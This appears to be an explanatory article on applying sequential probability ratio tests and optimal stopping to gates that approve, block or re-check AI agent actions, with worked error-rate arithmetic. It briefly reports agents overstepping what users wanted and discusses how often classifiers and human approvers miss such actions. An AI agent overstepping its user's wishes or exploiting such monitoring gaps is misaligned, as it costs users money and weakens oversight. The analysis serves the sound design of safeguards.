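# Sequential hypothesis testing for approving or halting AI agent actions

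## What does it mean to test an agent's action?

Sequential hypothesis testing is a statistical method that, unlike an ordinary test, does not fix the sample size in advance. The tester examines observations one at a time and, after each, accepts a hypothesis, rejects it, or collects another observation. Abraham Wald and colleagues at Columbia University developed the method during the Second World War for industrial quality control, where it let inspectors stop before examining a full sample if the first few items gave enough evidence to decide.

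An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, many of them tool calls such as running a command, editing a file, sending an email or moving money. A person or an automated system has to decide which actions go ahead, usually on incomplete evidence. Developers mostly set the cut-offs for these decisions by judgement. Sequential tests, together with optimal stopping theory (the mathematics of when to stop gathering evidence and decide), might give them a firmer basis.

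A payment is one example of an agent's action. On November 13, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay merchants on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a security check on every purchase. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves the purchase with something like a fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Once users stop reviewing each purchase, some other mechanism will have to approve or reject it.

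### The gate between an agent and its tools

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) studies an approval gate that sits between an agent and its tools. The gate receives each tool call before it runs, checks it against rules the organisation has written, and returns ALLOW, DENY or REQUIRE_APPROVAL. If an agent asks to refund 450 dollars, for example, the gate can allow the refund, deny it, or hold it for a person to review. Operators also have kill switches, which are flags that stop an agent or a tool immediately. A separate setting determines what happens when the gate is unreachable. A fail-closed system refuses the call, while a fail-open system lets it run and records that it ran unchecked.

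A gate can come before or after the action. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists three common placements: approval before execution, review of the results afterward, and escalation to a person only when a risk signal appears. Most products combine several controls. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examines 21 production systems as of April 2026 and finds approval prompts in 15, limits on scope (which folders, which network addresses) in 16, and written policies in 14.

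Fixed rules usually run first. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), deny rules run before allow rules, and a person decides the remaining cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts actions by how easily someone can undo them, so a search runs freely but sending money always requires explicit approval. Some systems let the user choose how much freedom the agent has but still require approval for certain actions. The default setting in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, lets an agent edit files in the user's project folders but always requires approval to submit a workflow. For payments, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports plans for spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements.

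During 2026, automated reviewers began to replace the user in deciding the remaining requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can send these requests to a second agent instead of the user. In their illustrative snapshot of internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside a sandbox (a restricted environment) and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer route after four of those denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further in August. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a classifier would replace most approval prompts in new sessions of the company's coding agent on several paid plans. An organisation's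 deny rules still apply before the classifier runs (Anthropic).

### Two hypotheses and two errors

The gate has to choose between two hypotheses, that a proposed action is acceptable or that it is unacceptable, using evidence from verifiers. A verifier is any fallible source of judgement, whether a model, a program or a person. The gate makes a false approval when it lets an unacceptable action proceed, and a false alarm when it blocks an acceptable one. The designer chooses the permitted error rates α and β, where α is the fraction of unacceptable actions the gate may approve and β is the fraction of acceptable actions it may block.

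Someone has to define "acceptable" before an agent's action can be tested, and statistics cannot settle which definition is right. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent that plans a family holiday on a 5,000-dollar budget. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts a counteroffer that drops the checked bags. The user had authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered. A gate that approved these actions made no mistakes if "acceptable" means within the spending limit, but it made several if "acceptable" means what the user asked for.

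Given a definition, we can count both errors, approving forbidden actions and blocking permitted ones. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports both for two model-based gates, tested on constructed banking cases where explicit rules determined the right answer. The gate built on a general language model approved 2 of 103 forbidden actions and all 106 permitted ones. The other gate, which returned only a category and probabilities, would look better if only false approvals were counted, since it approved none of 106 forbidden actions, but it blocked 40 of 107 permitted ones.

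Both gates did worst on the third outcome, seeking more evidence. Khatchadourian's instructions called for "review" whenever a required fact was missing, as when the gate is given the date a referral offer expires but not today's date. The general model returned "review" in 56 of 107 such cases and approved 6. The category-only gate returned it in 2 of 108 and approved 36.

Even a correct REQUIRE_APPROVAL differs from the third outcome of a sequential test, because in most products the person's answer is final. A sequential test would treat that answer as one more observation from another fallible verifier and weight it by how often that verifier errs.

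### How much one answer is worth

The likelihood ratio measures that weight. It is the number of times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under the other:

$$\text{LR}(x)=\frac{P(x\mid\text{unacceptable})}{P(x\mid\text{acceptable})}$$

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both error rates for a working gate. An early version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from ordinary internal use. It also blocked 83% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, and let through the other 17%. A block is therefore strong evidence that an action is unacceptable, because it is about 208 times (0.83/0.004) more probable for an unacceptable action than for an acceptable one. A pass is fairly weak evidence that an action is acceptable, because it is only about six times (0.996/0.17) more probable for an acceptable action.

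These figures are rough because the two rates come from different datasets and the miss rate is based on only 52 overstepping actions. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, which puts the value of a pass somewhere between three and eleven.

The probability that an action is bad depends on how common bad actions are as well as on the likelihood ratio. If one proposed action in 1,000 is unacceptable, a block with a ratio of 208 raises the probability from 0.1% to about 17%, so most blocked actions would still be harmless. This is a reason to check flagged actions a second time, as Anthropic's classifier does. Its fast first stage flags 8.5% of ordinary actions, and a slower stage with written-out reasoning re-examines only the flagged actions, which reduces false alarms to 0.4%. However, false approvals rise from 6.6% with the first stage alone to 17% with both.

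The same arithmetic suggests that human approval is weak evidence. In August, Anthropic reported an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual approval prompts. Only 13.6% refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. In everyday use, people approve 97% of prompts. If that figure roughly holds for harmless commands, an approval raises the odds that a command is acceptable by a factor of only 0.97/0.864, or about 1.1, which is almost no evidence. Attentive users probably do better, because the testers were working in an unfamiliar environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic was making the case for its product. But the testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which makes it hard to give human approval a fixed weight.

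When observations are independent given the hypothesis, their likelihood ratios multiply. Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) compares the running product with an upper and a lower threshold.

### Which error the null hypothesis guards against

Many tests treat their two hypotheses unequally. They limit the rate of wrongly rejecting one of them, called the null hypothesis, to a stated level. A test therefore needs strong evidence to reject the null, but it can fail to reject it without any evidence. So the choice of null determines which of the two possible errors has a guaranteed limit on its rate.

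If the null hypothesis is that a payment is unacceptable, approving the payment means rejecting the null. With α at 5%, the test then approves at most one in twenty unacceptable payments. If the null is that the payment is acceptable, blocking it means rejecting the null, and the 5% limit applies to acceptable payments that are wrongly blocked. A gate could meet the first guarantee by blocking every payment, or the second by approving every payment.

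The literature uses both arrangements. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) models an applicant who runs sequential experiments and wins approval once the evidence against the null reaches a threshold, so the burden of proof falls on the applicant. In two tests built for AI agents, the null instead favors the agent. The null in *E-valuator* (2025) is that the agent's run will end in a correct result, and a run that finishes without a rejection counts as correct. The null in *AgentAssay* (2026) is that the agent's pass rate meets its target. Both papers use α for the rate of wrongly rejecting a good run or a good agent, a false-alarm rate that corresponds to β here.

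Assuming that an agent's action is fine until evidence suggests otherwise is reasonable when the main harm would be stopping good work. It is the wrong approach for an irreversible payment, because limiting how often good actions are halted does not limit how much money is sent in error. Wald's test can bound the probabilities of both halting a good action and approving a bad one, if the designer knows how probable each observation is under both hypotheses.

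### Action, task and standing permission

People use "approving an agent" for at least three decisions, and each has its own kind of evidence.

One question is whether a single proposed action may run. Here an observation is a verifier's answer, such as a classifier's verdict, a person's click or the result of a lookup. The reviewer in Codex can run read-only checks to fill in missing context, though OpenAI's *Auto-review* notes that it rarely does. A timeout is harder to classify. OpenAI treats it separately from a denial and tells the main agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. Repeating the question may add little information. Khatchadourian put each banking case to each gate three times, and the category-only gate returned the same wrong verdict all three times in 46 of the 105 cases with a full set of answers.

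The decision to approve or deny an action affects whether anyone later learns if that decision was right. People may learn whether an approved payment was a mistake, perhaps weeks later through a card dispute, but they seldom learn this about a denied payment because nobody sees what it would have led to. A gate's records are therefore likely to contain more information about its false approvals than about its false alarms.

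A test can also help decide whether to halt a task in progress. The evidence is the trajectory, the sequence of the agent's actions and their results, and each observation is a verifier's score for the run up to a given step. We learn whether the run succeeded only if it finishes and someone checks the result, so we can't find out whether a halted run would have succeeded.

A low error rate per action does not guarantee a low error rate for the whole task. If 0.4% of actions trigger false alarms, independently of one another, a harmless run of 100 actions has a 33% chance of at least one. Wagman's holiday example shows the opposite failure, where each payment stays within its limit but the trip is still wrong. Current products halt runs by counting denials. Claude Code, as Anthropic first described it, stops the agent and turns to the user after 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session. OpenAI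 interrupts Codex after 3 in a row or 10 within the last 50 reviews. Neither description gives an error rate for its cut-off. With a fixed total, false alarms alone can also halt a long session. At a rate of 0.4%, a harmless session would collect 20 denials in about 5,000 actions on average.

A test can also decide standing permission, meaning whether an agent may keep doing a certain kind of task without asking each time. Each observation is then one completed task, graded as a pass or a fail. *AgentAssay* runs an agent repeatedly and tests, for example, the hypothesis that its pass rate is at least 90% against the hypothesis that it is 80% or less. The possible results are PASS, FAIL and "continue testing". Developers can grade every trial in a test suite, but in deployment they learn whether a task passed only if somebody inspects the finished work.

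In practice, a user's click often decides whether an agent may act. OpenAI's Codex lets users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests considering automatic approval for any type of action that users always accept. Wang and colleagues object that such clicks only widen an agent's permissions, with no principled way to narrow them. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow practically any command. If an approving click has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, a long record of clicks is poor evidence that the approved actions were acceptable.

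## How does a test choose between approving, blocking and checking again?

The SPRT approves an action when the evidence reaches one threshold and blocks it when the evidence reaches the other. While the evidence is between the two thresholds, the test collects another answer.

Sequential testing grew out of a complaint from the US Navy. Standard firing trials required thousands of rounds, even when an experienced officer could see much sooner that a new design was clearly better or worse. Captain Garret Schuyler of the Bureau of Ordnance wanted a rule, fixed in advance, for ending a trial early (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, *A Review of Sequential Analysis*, 2020). W. Allen Wallis, who directed the wartime statistics group at Columbia, worked on the problem with the economist Milton Friedman and then took it to Wald. *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (Conversable Economist, 2020)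 quotes Wallis's account that Wald first guessed such tests would be less powerful than existing ones, but phoned a day later to say that they were more powerful and that he knew how to make them. The results stayed secret for a time, and Wald published them in June 1945 in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

### Where the two thresholds come from

It helps to turn the likelihood ratio over, with "acceptable" on top, so that positive evidence favors approval. Taking logarithms lets the test add instead of multiply. After $n$ answers, the running total is

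$$S_n=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{acceptable})}{P(x_i\mid\text{unacceptable})}$$

and the rule is

$$\text{approve if } S_n\ge\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha},\qquad\text{block if } S_n\le\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

with another query in every other case. As before, α is the permitted rate of false approvals and β the permitted rate of false alarms.

*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, gives a short proof of the inequalities behind these formulas. Let $A$ be the upper threshold before taking the logarithm. The test approves only after a sequence of answers that is at least $A$ times more probable for an acceptable action than for an unacceptable one. This is true of every approving sequence, so it is also true of their combined probability: the chance of approving an acceptable action is at least $A$ times the chance of approving an unacceptable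 one. If α* and β* are the test's actual error rates, then

$$1-\beta^*\ge A\,\alpha^*,\qquad \beta^*\le B\,(1-\alpha^*)$$

where the second inequality comes from the same argument applied to the lower threshold $B$. Wald treated both as equalities, put in the permitted rates, and solved for $A$ and $B$.

Because the true relations are inequalities, the actual error rates can differ from the permitted ones, but they can exceed them only slightly. The false approval rate can't exceed α/(1−β), the false alarm rate can't exceed β/(1−α), and the two can't add up to more than α + β. With α at 1% and β at 5%, the worst cases are 1.05% and 5.05%. A designer who needs to keep the rates strictly within α and β can use 1/α and β as the thresholds before taking logarithms. The limits hold whether unacceptable actions are common or rare, because the false approval rate is measured only among unacceptable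 actions and the false alarm rate only among acceptable ones.

### One verifier, queried repeatedly

Suppose a verifier votes "safe" on 90% of safe actions and 30% of unsafe ones, and flags the rest. Relying on a single vote would approve far too many unsafe payments. The designer wants at most 1% false approvals and 5% false alarms, and can query the verifier about the same action as often as necessary. For now, assume that its errors are independent across queries, although this is often untrue of a single model.

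The upper threshold is ln(0.95/0.01), or 4.55, and the lower one is ln(0.05/0.99), or −2.99. A safe vote is three times as likely for a safe action as for an unsafe one, so it adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the total. A flag is seven times as likely for an unsafe action as for a safe one, so it subtracts ln 7, or 1.95. Five straight safe votes bring the total to 5.49, which approves the action, while four bring it only to 4.39. Two straight flags bring it to −3.89, which blocks the action.

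Mixed votes take longer, because each flag cancels nearly two safe votes:

| Query | Vote | Running total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | 1.10 | query again |
| 2 | flag | −0.85 | query again |
| 3 | safe | 0.25 | query again |
| 4 | safe | 1.35 | query again |
| 5 | safe | 2.45 | query again |
| 6 | safe | 3.55 | query again |
| 7 | safe | 4.65 | approve |

Wald estimated the average number of queries from the fact that the average total at stopping equals the average number of votes times the average change per vote. On a safe action, a vote adds 0.79 on average (0.9 × 1.10 − 0.1 × 1.95). If the total always stopped exactly on a threshold, it would end at 4.55 in 95% of cases and at −2.99 in 5%, for an average of 4.18. Dividing 4.18 by 0.79 gives about 5.3 queries. On an unsafe action, the average change is −1.03 and the average final total is −2.91, which gives about 2.8 queries.

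The total moves in jumps, so it usually lands past the threshold, which statisticians call overshoot. Calculated over all possible vote sequences, the true averages are about 6.3 queries for a safe action and 3.9 for an unsafe one, each roughly one more than Wald's approximation. Overshoot also makes errors rarer than the designer asked for. The test approves about 0.6% of unsafe actions and blocks about 1.9% of safe ones.

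The MIT notes also show how to bound the effect without counting sequences. A safe vote multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3, so the ratio at approval is between 95 and 285. This puts the false approval rate between 0.34% and 1.03%.

A test with a fixed number of votes would need 11 to meet the same limits, and it would approve an action that received at least eight safe votes. Its actual error rates would be about 0.4% and 1.9%, close to those of the sequential test. Collecting votes one at a time therefore takes a bit over 40% fewer queries on safe actions and about 65% fewer on unsafe ones.

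### What the optimality theorem covers

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that, under certain conditions, any test whose two error rates are no higher than the SPRT's needs at least as many observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. This result is surprisingly strong, according to the MIT notes, because one might expect a test to need fewer observations on safe actions by using more on unsafe ones.

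The theorem requires two simple hypotheses, meaning each specifies the exact probability of every possible answer. For example, a simple hypothesis can state that the verifier votes safe 30% of the time, but not that it votes safe at most 30% of the time. The answers must also be independent, with the same probabilities at every query.

The theorem compares the SPRT only with tests that match its actual error rates. These can be lower than the rates the designer asked for, so a different test may meet the requested limits with fewer queries on average. In the running example, raising the lower threshold from −2.99 to −2.79 lets the test block after one safe vote and two flags. False alarms rise from 1.9% to about 3.3%, still under the 5% limit, and the averages fall to 6.2 and 3.4 queries. Wald's formulas give good starting thresholds, but a designer with a simple verifier should calculate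 the exact error rates and adjust the thresholds.

The theorem also takes the permitted error rates as given. Choosing them well depends on what errors and checks cost.

### Borderline actions and deadlines

Real actions fall into more than two types. The verifier flags some obviously dangerous actions almost every time, but other unsafe actions are ambiguous. If the verifier would vote "safe" on a particular action 64% of the time, the gains and losses roughly cancel, and chance largely determines which threshold the total reaches. The test then needs about nine queries on average, more than for a clearly safe or clearly unsafe action, and approves the action a little over 40% of the time.

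The chance of approval rises steadily with the rate of safe votes, so the limit on false approvals covers actions that would draw safe votes less than 30% of the time, and the limit on false alarms covers those above 90%. Neither limit applies between those rates. The designer should therefore place the two hypotheses at the edges of a range in which either decision would be tolerable. If approving an action that draws safe votes 50% of the time would be a disaster, then 30% is too low for the "unsafe" hypothesis.

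Statisticians have also looked for tests that need fewer samples when the true value lies between the two hypotheses. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Sequential probability ratio test* lists several papers on the Kiefer–Weiss problem, which is to find the test whose largest average sample size is as small as possible. One proposal, Gary Lorden's 2-SPRT from 1976, compares each hypothesis with a value between them and stops when the evidence rules one out. For votes like these, its thresholds move closer together as evidence accumulates, so it always finishes within a known number of queries.

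Wald's test has no maximum length. It ends eventually, because the probability that it is still running shrinks at least geometrically, according to a proof in the MIT notes. But an agent waiting to make a payment may have a deadline. Wojton and colleagues report that a US military handbook on reliability testing advises planners to budget for the longest test they can allow, not the expected length.

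A deadline changes the error rates because the gate must decide cases that are still undecided. If the gate in the running example has to decide after ten votes, about 4% of safe actions and 2% of unsafe ones will still lie between the thresholds. Approving them all would raise false approvals to about 3%, three times the limit. Blocking them all keeps false approvals below 0.6% but raises false alarms to about 6%, slightly over their limit. Allowing 13 votes before blocking the undecided cases meets both limits, with false alarms at about 3.4%. The gate could also escalate the undecided cases to a person, but that person's errors count toward the total.

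### The fewest checks any test can use

Wald's approximate averages turn out to be lower bounds for every possible test. If the checks are independent and a test meets both error limits, then on acceptable actions its average number of checks $E[N]$ satisfies

$$E[N\mid\text{acceptable}]\ \ge\ \frac{(1-\beta)\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}+\beta\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}}{D}$$

Here $D$ is the average amount that one check adds to the total when the action is acceptable, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The numerator is the average evidence that a decision with such low error rates requires, and all of that evidence has to come from the checks. In the running example the bound is 4.18/0.79, or 5.3 queries. No stopping rule can get below that with the same verifier, but a better verifier would lower the bound.

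The bound grows quickly as the two hypotheses approach each other. If the verifier votes "safe" on a fraction $p$ of safe actions and $p-\delta$ of unsafe ones, then for small δ

$$D\approx\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

so halving the gap takes about four times as many checks. Keep the verifier's 90% rate on safe actions and let its rate on unsafe ones rise. At 30% the minimum average is 5.3 queries, at 80% it is 114, at 85% it is 383, and at 89% it is about 8,000. A gate can in theory compensate for a weak verifier by asking again, but past a certain point this is no longer practical.

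Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *ConSol*, which uses the SPRT to decide when to stop sampling answers from a language model. Their test uses the counts of the two most frequent answers to decide whether the leader's share of those is 0.5 or 0.5001. With ordinary error limits of 5% and 10%, telling these apart would take about 100 million samples. They avoided this by letting the test miss a true leader at a rate close to 1−α, where α is their limit on declaring a leader that isn't there. But a weighted coin that declared a leader with probability α, regardless of the answers, would satisfy both limits, so the error guarantee means almost nothing here. The method did work well in their experiments. On a set of competition mathematics problems, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting scored 96.7% with 84.5% fewer tokens than when it always sampled 40 answers, with no loss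 of accuracy.

Ruling out rare harm also takes many tasks. An agent that causes harm on 1 task in 1,000 will complete $n$ independent tasks without harm with probability $0.999^n$, which falls to 1% at about 4,600 tasks. A tester therefore needs about 4,600 harmless tasks in a row to exclude that rate with a 1% chance of error. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, the tester would need about 460,000.

Sequential testing saves time only when something goes wrong. It can't reduce the number of clean tasks needed for approval, because each one adds only about 0.001 to the total. That number is even higher if the tester will accept an agent that occasionally does harm. To distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000 with the running example's error limits, the test needs at least 5,058 clean tasks. A single harmful task cancels out more than 2,500 clean ones, and an agent whose true rate is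 1 in 10,000 would need about 6,200 tasks on average.

Somebody also has to grade all of these tasks. Sequential tests are hard to run when scoring one trial takes longer than the interval before the next, as Wojton and colleagues note in weapons testing. The same problem arises when an agent finishes hundreds of tasks a day and people inspect only a few.

### Voting on each of a million steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a system that used a simple form of the SPRT more than a million times in a row. The system had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move counts as failure.

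Their system gives each move to a separate model call, which receives only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It samples several answers for each move and accepts the first one to lead every other by $k$ votes.

With only two candidate answers, this rule is exactly an SPRT. Suppose each vote is correct with probability $p$ and independent of the others. A vote for the first candidate multiplies the likelihood ratio in its favor by $p/(1-p)$, and a vote for the second divides it by the same number. The log likelihood ratio is therefore the lead in votes times a constant, and waiting for a lead of $k$ amounts to setting two symmetric thresholds. The lead changes by one vote at a time, so it always lands exactly on a threshold. Without overshoot, Wald's inequalities become equalities, and the probability of accepting the right answer is

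$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The MIT notes cover the same case, and one of their exercises shows that a sequential test can need fewer votes. When each vote is right two-thirds of the time, a fixed test needs 23 votes to bring both error rates under 5%. A test that stops when one side leads by five votes needs about 14 votes on average and is wrong 3% of the time.

Using the lead in votes works here because votes for either candidate have equal weight. It would be the wrong rule for the running example, where a flag counts almost twice as much as a safe vote.

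The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate per step by about $p/(1-p)$, so a task that is longer by that factor needs just one more vote to have the same chance of success. Meyerson and colleagues measured a $p$ close to 99.9% when the model's responses were short. If $p$ is 99.9%, a million-step task would succeed only about 35% of the time with a lead of two, but 99.9% of the time with a lead of three. A task a thousand times longer would need a lead of four.

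The system required a lead of three votes, used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The votes settled most moves within the first three rounds. One move took 18 rounds, which would practically never happen if every vote had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these tended to come with repeated errors on the same move.

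The result shows that the arithmetic can work at scale under favorable conditions. Every move had one correct answer, the prompt contained a working strategy, and the researchers could measure $p$ in advance because they knew the solution. The method also works only if the right answer is the most probable one. If the model is more likely than not to give the same wrong answer, requiring a larger lead makes the method more likely to choose it. Approving an agent's payment is harder in each of these respects.

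### Testing whether an agent has got worse

*AgentAssay* (March 2026) applies the SPRT to a whole agent instead of a single action. A developer can use it to check whether a change to the agent's prompt, tools or model has made the agent worse.

The paper's example compares pass rates of 90% and 80%, and lets the test fail a good agent 5% of the time and pass a regressed one 10% of the time. When the test is used to approve agents, passing a regressed one is the more dangerous error, yet it is allowed twice as often. A failed run is twice as probable for the regressed agent, while a successful run is only 1.125 times more probable for the good one, so one failure counts as much as almost six successes. The test ends with FAIL after five straight failures, but it takes at least 20 straight successes to end with PASS.

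The paper states that this test needs about 52 runs on average if the agent is fine and 34 if it has regressed, but its own formulas give about 54 in both cases. For the good agent, the average evidence at stopping is 1.99, and each run contributes 0.0367. For the regressed agent, the figures are 2.38 and 0.0444. Since these averages are lower bounds, no test with those error limits could average 34 runs. An agent whose true pass rate is about 85% would take longer, around 80 runs.

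*AgentAssay*'s comparison with a fixed test also needs correcting. The paper puts the fixed sample at 109 runs, but the formula it cites gives 190, because that formula is meant for comparing two measured pass rates. Testing one pass rate against a fixed target takes about 100 runs, so the sequential test saves a little under half of the runs, not the 52% and 69% in the example. That saving still matters, because the paper estimates that a complex run on a frontier model costs 5 to 15 dollars.

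*AgentAssay* reports that the SPRT cut the number of runs by 78% in experiments with five models and 7,605 runs in total. That is more than the formula predicts for an agent with a success rate of exactly 90% or 80%, but plausible for agents well outside that range. An agent that never fails would pass after 20 runs, a saving of about 80%. The saving depends mostly on how far the agent is from the borderline, which the developer doesn't know before testing.

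## When is another check worth its cost?

Optimal stopping theory provides a way to calculate the error limits that Wald's test requires as inputs, based on the cost of each kind of error and the cost of each check.

*Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) studies the general problem, in which a decision-maker can at every stage either stop and act, with a loss if the action is wrong, or learn more at a cost. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem*, a lecture with working code, covers the case of two hypotheses. To use it, the designer of a gate must supply the probability π that an action is unsafe before any check, the loss $L_a$ from approving an unsafe action, the loss $L_b$ from blocking a safe one, and the cost $c$ of a check. The losses and the cost can be in dollars or any other common unit, because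 only their ratios affect the decision.

### Why the best rule has two thresholds

Let $p$ be the current probability that the action is unsafe. Each answer $x$ from a verifier changes it by Bayes' rule:

$$p'=\frac{p\,P(x\mid\text{unsafe})}{p\,P(x\mid\text{unsafe})+(1-p)\,P(x\mid\text{safe})}$$

Approving now loses $pL_a$ on average, and blocking now loses $(1-p)L_b$. Checking costs $c$, plus whatever the gate goes on to lose once it has the answer. If $J(p)$ is the lowest expected loss starting from $p$, then

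$$J(p)=\min\{\,pL_a,\ (1-p)L_b,\ c+E[J(p')]\,\}$$

$J$ appears on both sides of the equation, but a computer can solve it by repeated substitution. With no checks available, $J$ is the smaller of the first two terms. Substituting that function into the right-hand side gives the lowest loss with at most one check. Substituting the result gives the lowest loss with at most two, and the computer repeats this until the values of $J$ stop changing.

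When the gate is certain that an action is safe, it approves, because approving loses nothing and checking still costs $c$. For the same reason, it blocks when it is certain that the action is unsafe. Checking is best in a single range between these extremes, because the expected loss from checking is a concave function of $p$, the probability that the action is unsafe. To see why, suppose the gate is told, without running a check, whether an action came from a riskier or a safer batch. It could ignore this information, so having it can't raise the expected loss, which makes the function concave. The loss from approving is a straight line that starts at zero, below the concave curve, so it can cross the curve only once. The same argument applies to blocking, starting from the other end.

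If checks are expensive enough, the two thresholds meet and the gate never checks. QuantEcon shows that this must happen once $c$ reaches $L_aL_b/(L_a+L_b)$.

This rule is an SPRT. The odds that an action is unsafe equal the prior odds divided by the likelihood ratio (with "acceptable" in the numerator), so a threshold on the probability is also a threshold on the likelihood ratio. The thresholds stay fixed from check to check because the prospects from a given $p$ don't depend on how many checks led there. Wald and Wolfowitz used the converse, that every SPRT is the best rule for some pair of losses and some penalty per check.

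Exact thresholds for given losses are hard to find in general, and statisticians often use approximations (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025, *A Simple Geometric Proof*). For one verifier that answers yes or no, the repetition above is quick. If the verifier's accuracy is uncertain, the thresholds can move over time. *Bayesian Sequential Composite Hypothesis Testing in Discrete Time* (2021) shows that they move in only one direction for a large class of such problems.

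### The running example with prices

The verifier from the previous section votes "safe" on 90% of safe actions and 30% of unsafe ones. Suppose 2% of payments like this one are unsafe, a false approval costs 100, a false alarm costs 5, and a check costs 0.1.

Approving the payment immediately has an expected loss of 2.0, and blocking it immediately has an expected loss of 4.9. With one check, a safe vote lowers the probability that the payment is unsafe to 0.68%, and a flag raises it to 12.5%, so the gate should approve after a safe vote and block after a flag. Unsafe payments that get a safe vote contribute 0.02 × 0.3 × 100 = 0.60 to the expected loss, and safe payments that get a flag contribute 0.98 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.49. Adding 0.10 for the check itself gives a total expected loss of 1.19.

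The check helps only because a flag would change the gate's decision. If the gate were going to approve either way, safe votes would contribute 0.60 to the expected loss and flags 1.40, for the same total of 2.0 as without the check, and running the check would add 0.1 with no benefit. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves in general that information doesn't change the average loss of an action that will happen regardless. A system that scores checks by how much they reduce the risk of a fixed action will therefore never rate one as worth running.

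### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

After one safe vote, the action has a 0.68% probability of being harmful, and approving it would lose 0.68 on average. If one more check flagged the action, that probability would rise to 4.5%, still below the 4.8% (5/105) threshold for blocking. The gate would approve whatever the result, so a single further check is worthless.

Allowing up to two further checks is worthwhile, though. The gate runs one more check, runs a second only if the first raises a flag, and blocks only if both do. Two flags would raise the probability to 25%, which is high enough for the gate to block. This plan reduces the expected loss by about 0.28. The checks cost about 0.11 on average, because the second is needed only about 10% of the time.

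The full solution approves when the probability falls below about 0.21% and blocks when it rises above about 95%. Two safe votes leave the probability at 0.23%, so the gate needs three in a row to approve, and it needs four flags in a row to block. The next table compares this solution with simpler rules on the same payment.

| Rule | Unsafe payments approved | Safe payments blocked | Average checks | Expected cost |
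|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve at once | 100% | 0% | 0 | 2.00 |
| Check once, then decide | 30% | 10% | 1 | 1.19 |
| Look one check ahead each time | 32% | 2.1% | 1.3 | 0.87 |
| SPRT set for 1% and 5% errors | 0.6% | 1.9% | 6.3 | 0.73 |
| Best rule | 4.9% | 0.04% | 4.0 | 0.49 |

The rule that looks one check ahead approves a payment after its first safe vote, but 30% of unsafe payments also receive one. The best rule costs a little over half as much as this one.

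The SPRT from the previous section costs about 50% more than the best rule because its error limits don't suit these prices. It spends too much on extra checks that make false approvals very rare, and it blocks too many safe payments. On the log scale, it approves at 4.55 and blocks at −2.99, while the best rule approves at about 2.29 and blocks at about −6.79.

An optimal rule can still make frequent errors, because reducing them further would cost more than it saves. This one approves nearly 5% of unsafe payments, and in QuantEcon's example, with losses of 25 and a cost of 1.25 per observation, decisions are right only 80% of the time. If a check in the running example cost 1.0 instead of 0.1, the best rule would be to approve without checking. The same would be true if fewer than about 0.21% of payments were unsafe, which is a problem when harmful actions are rare but an agent takes a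 great many actions.

Wang and colleagues tested the value of looking further ahead with AMV-Guard, a gate that decides whether an agent should act on a stored memory such as a delivery address, verify it first, or decline. The gate normally picks the check with the highest value one step ahead. If no single check has positive value, it looks for a pair worth running together. On development data, looking for pairs raised the share of safe actions the gate approved from 17% to 100%, and the gate approved no harmful actions either way. The average cost of checks rose from 0.06 to 1.21. Looking only one step ahead led to too many refusals here but too many approvals in the payment example, because a gate that stops too early gives whichever answer looks best at that point.

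### When to pass the decision to a person

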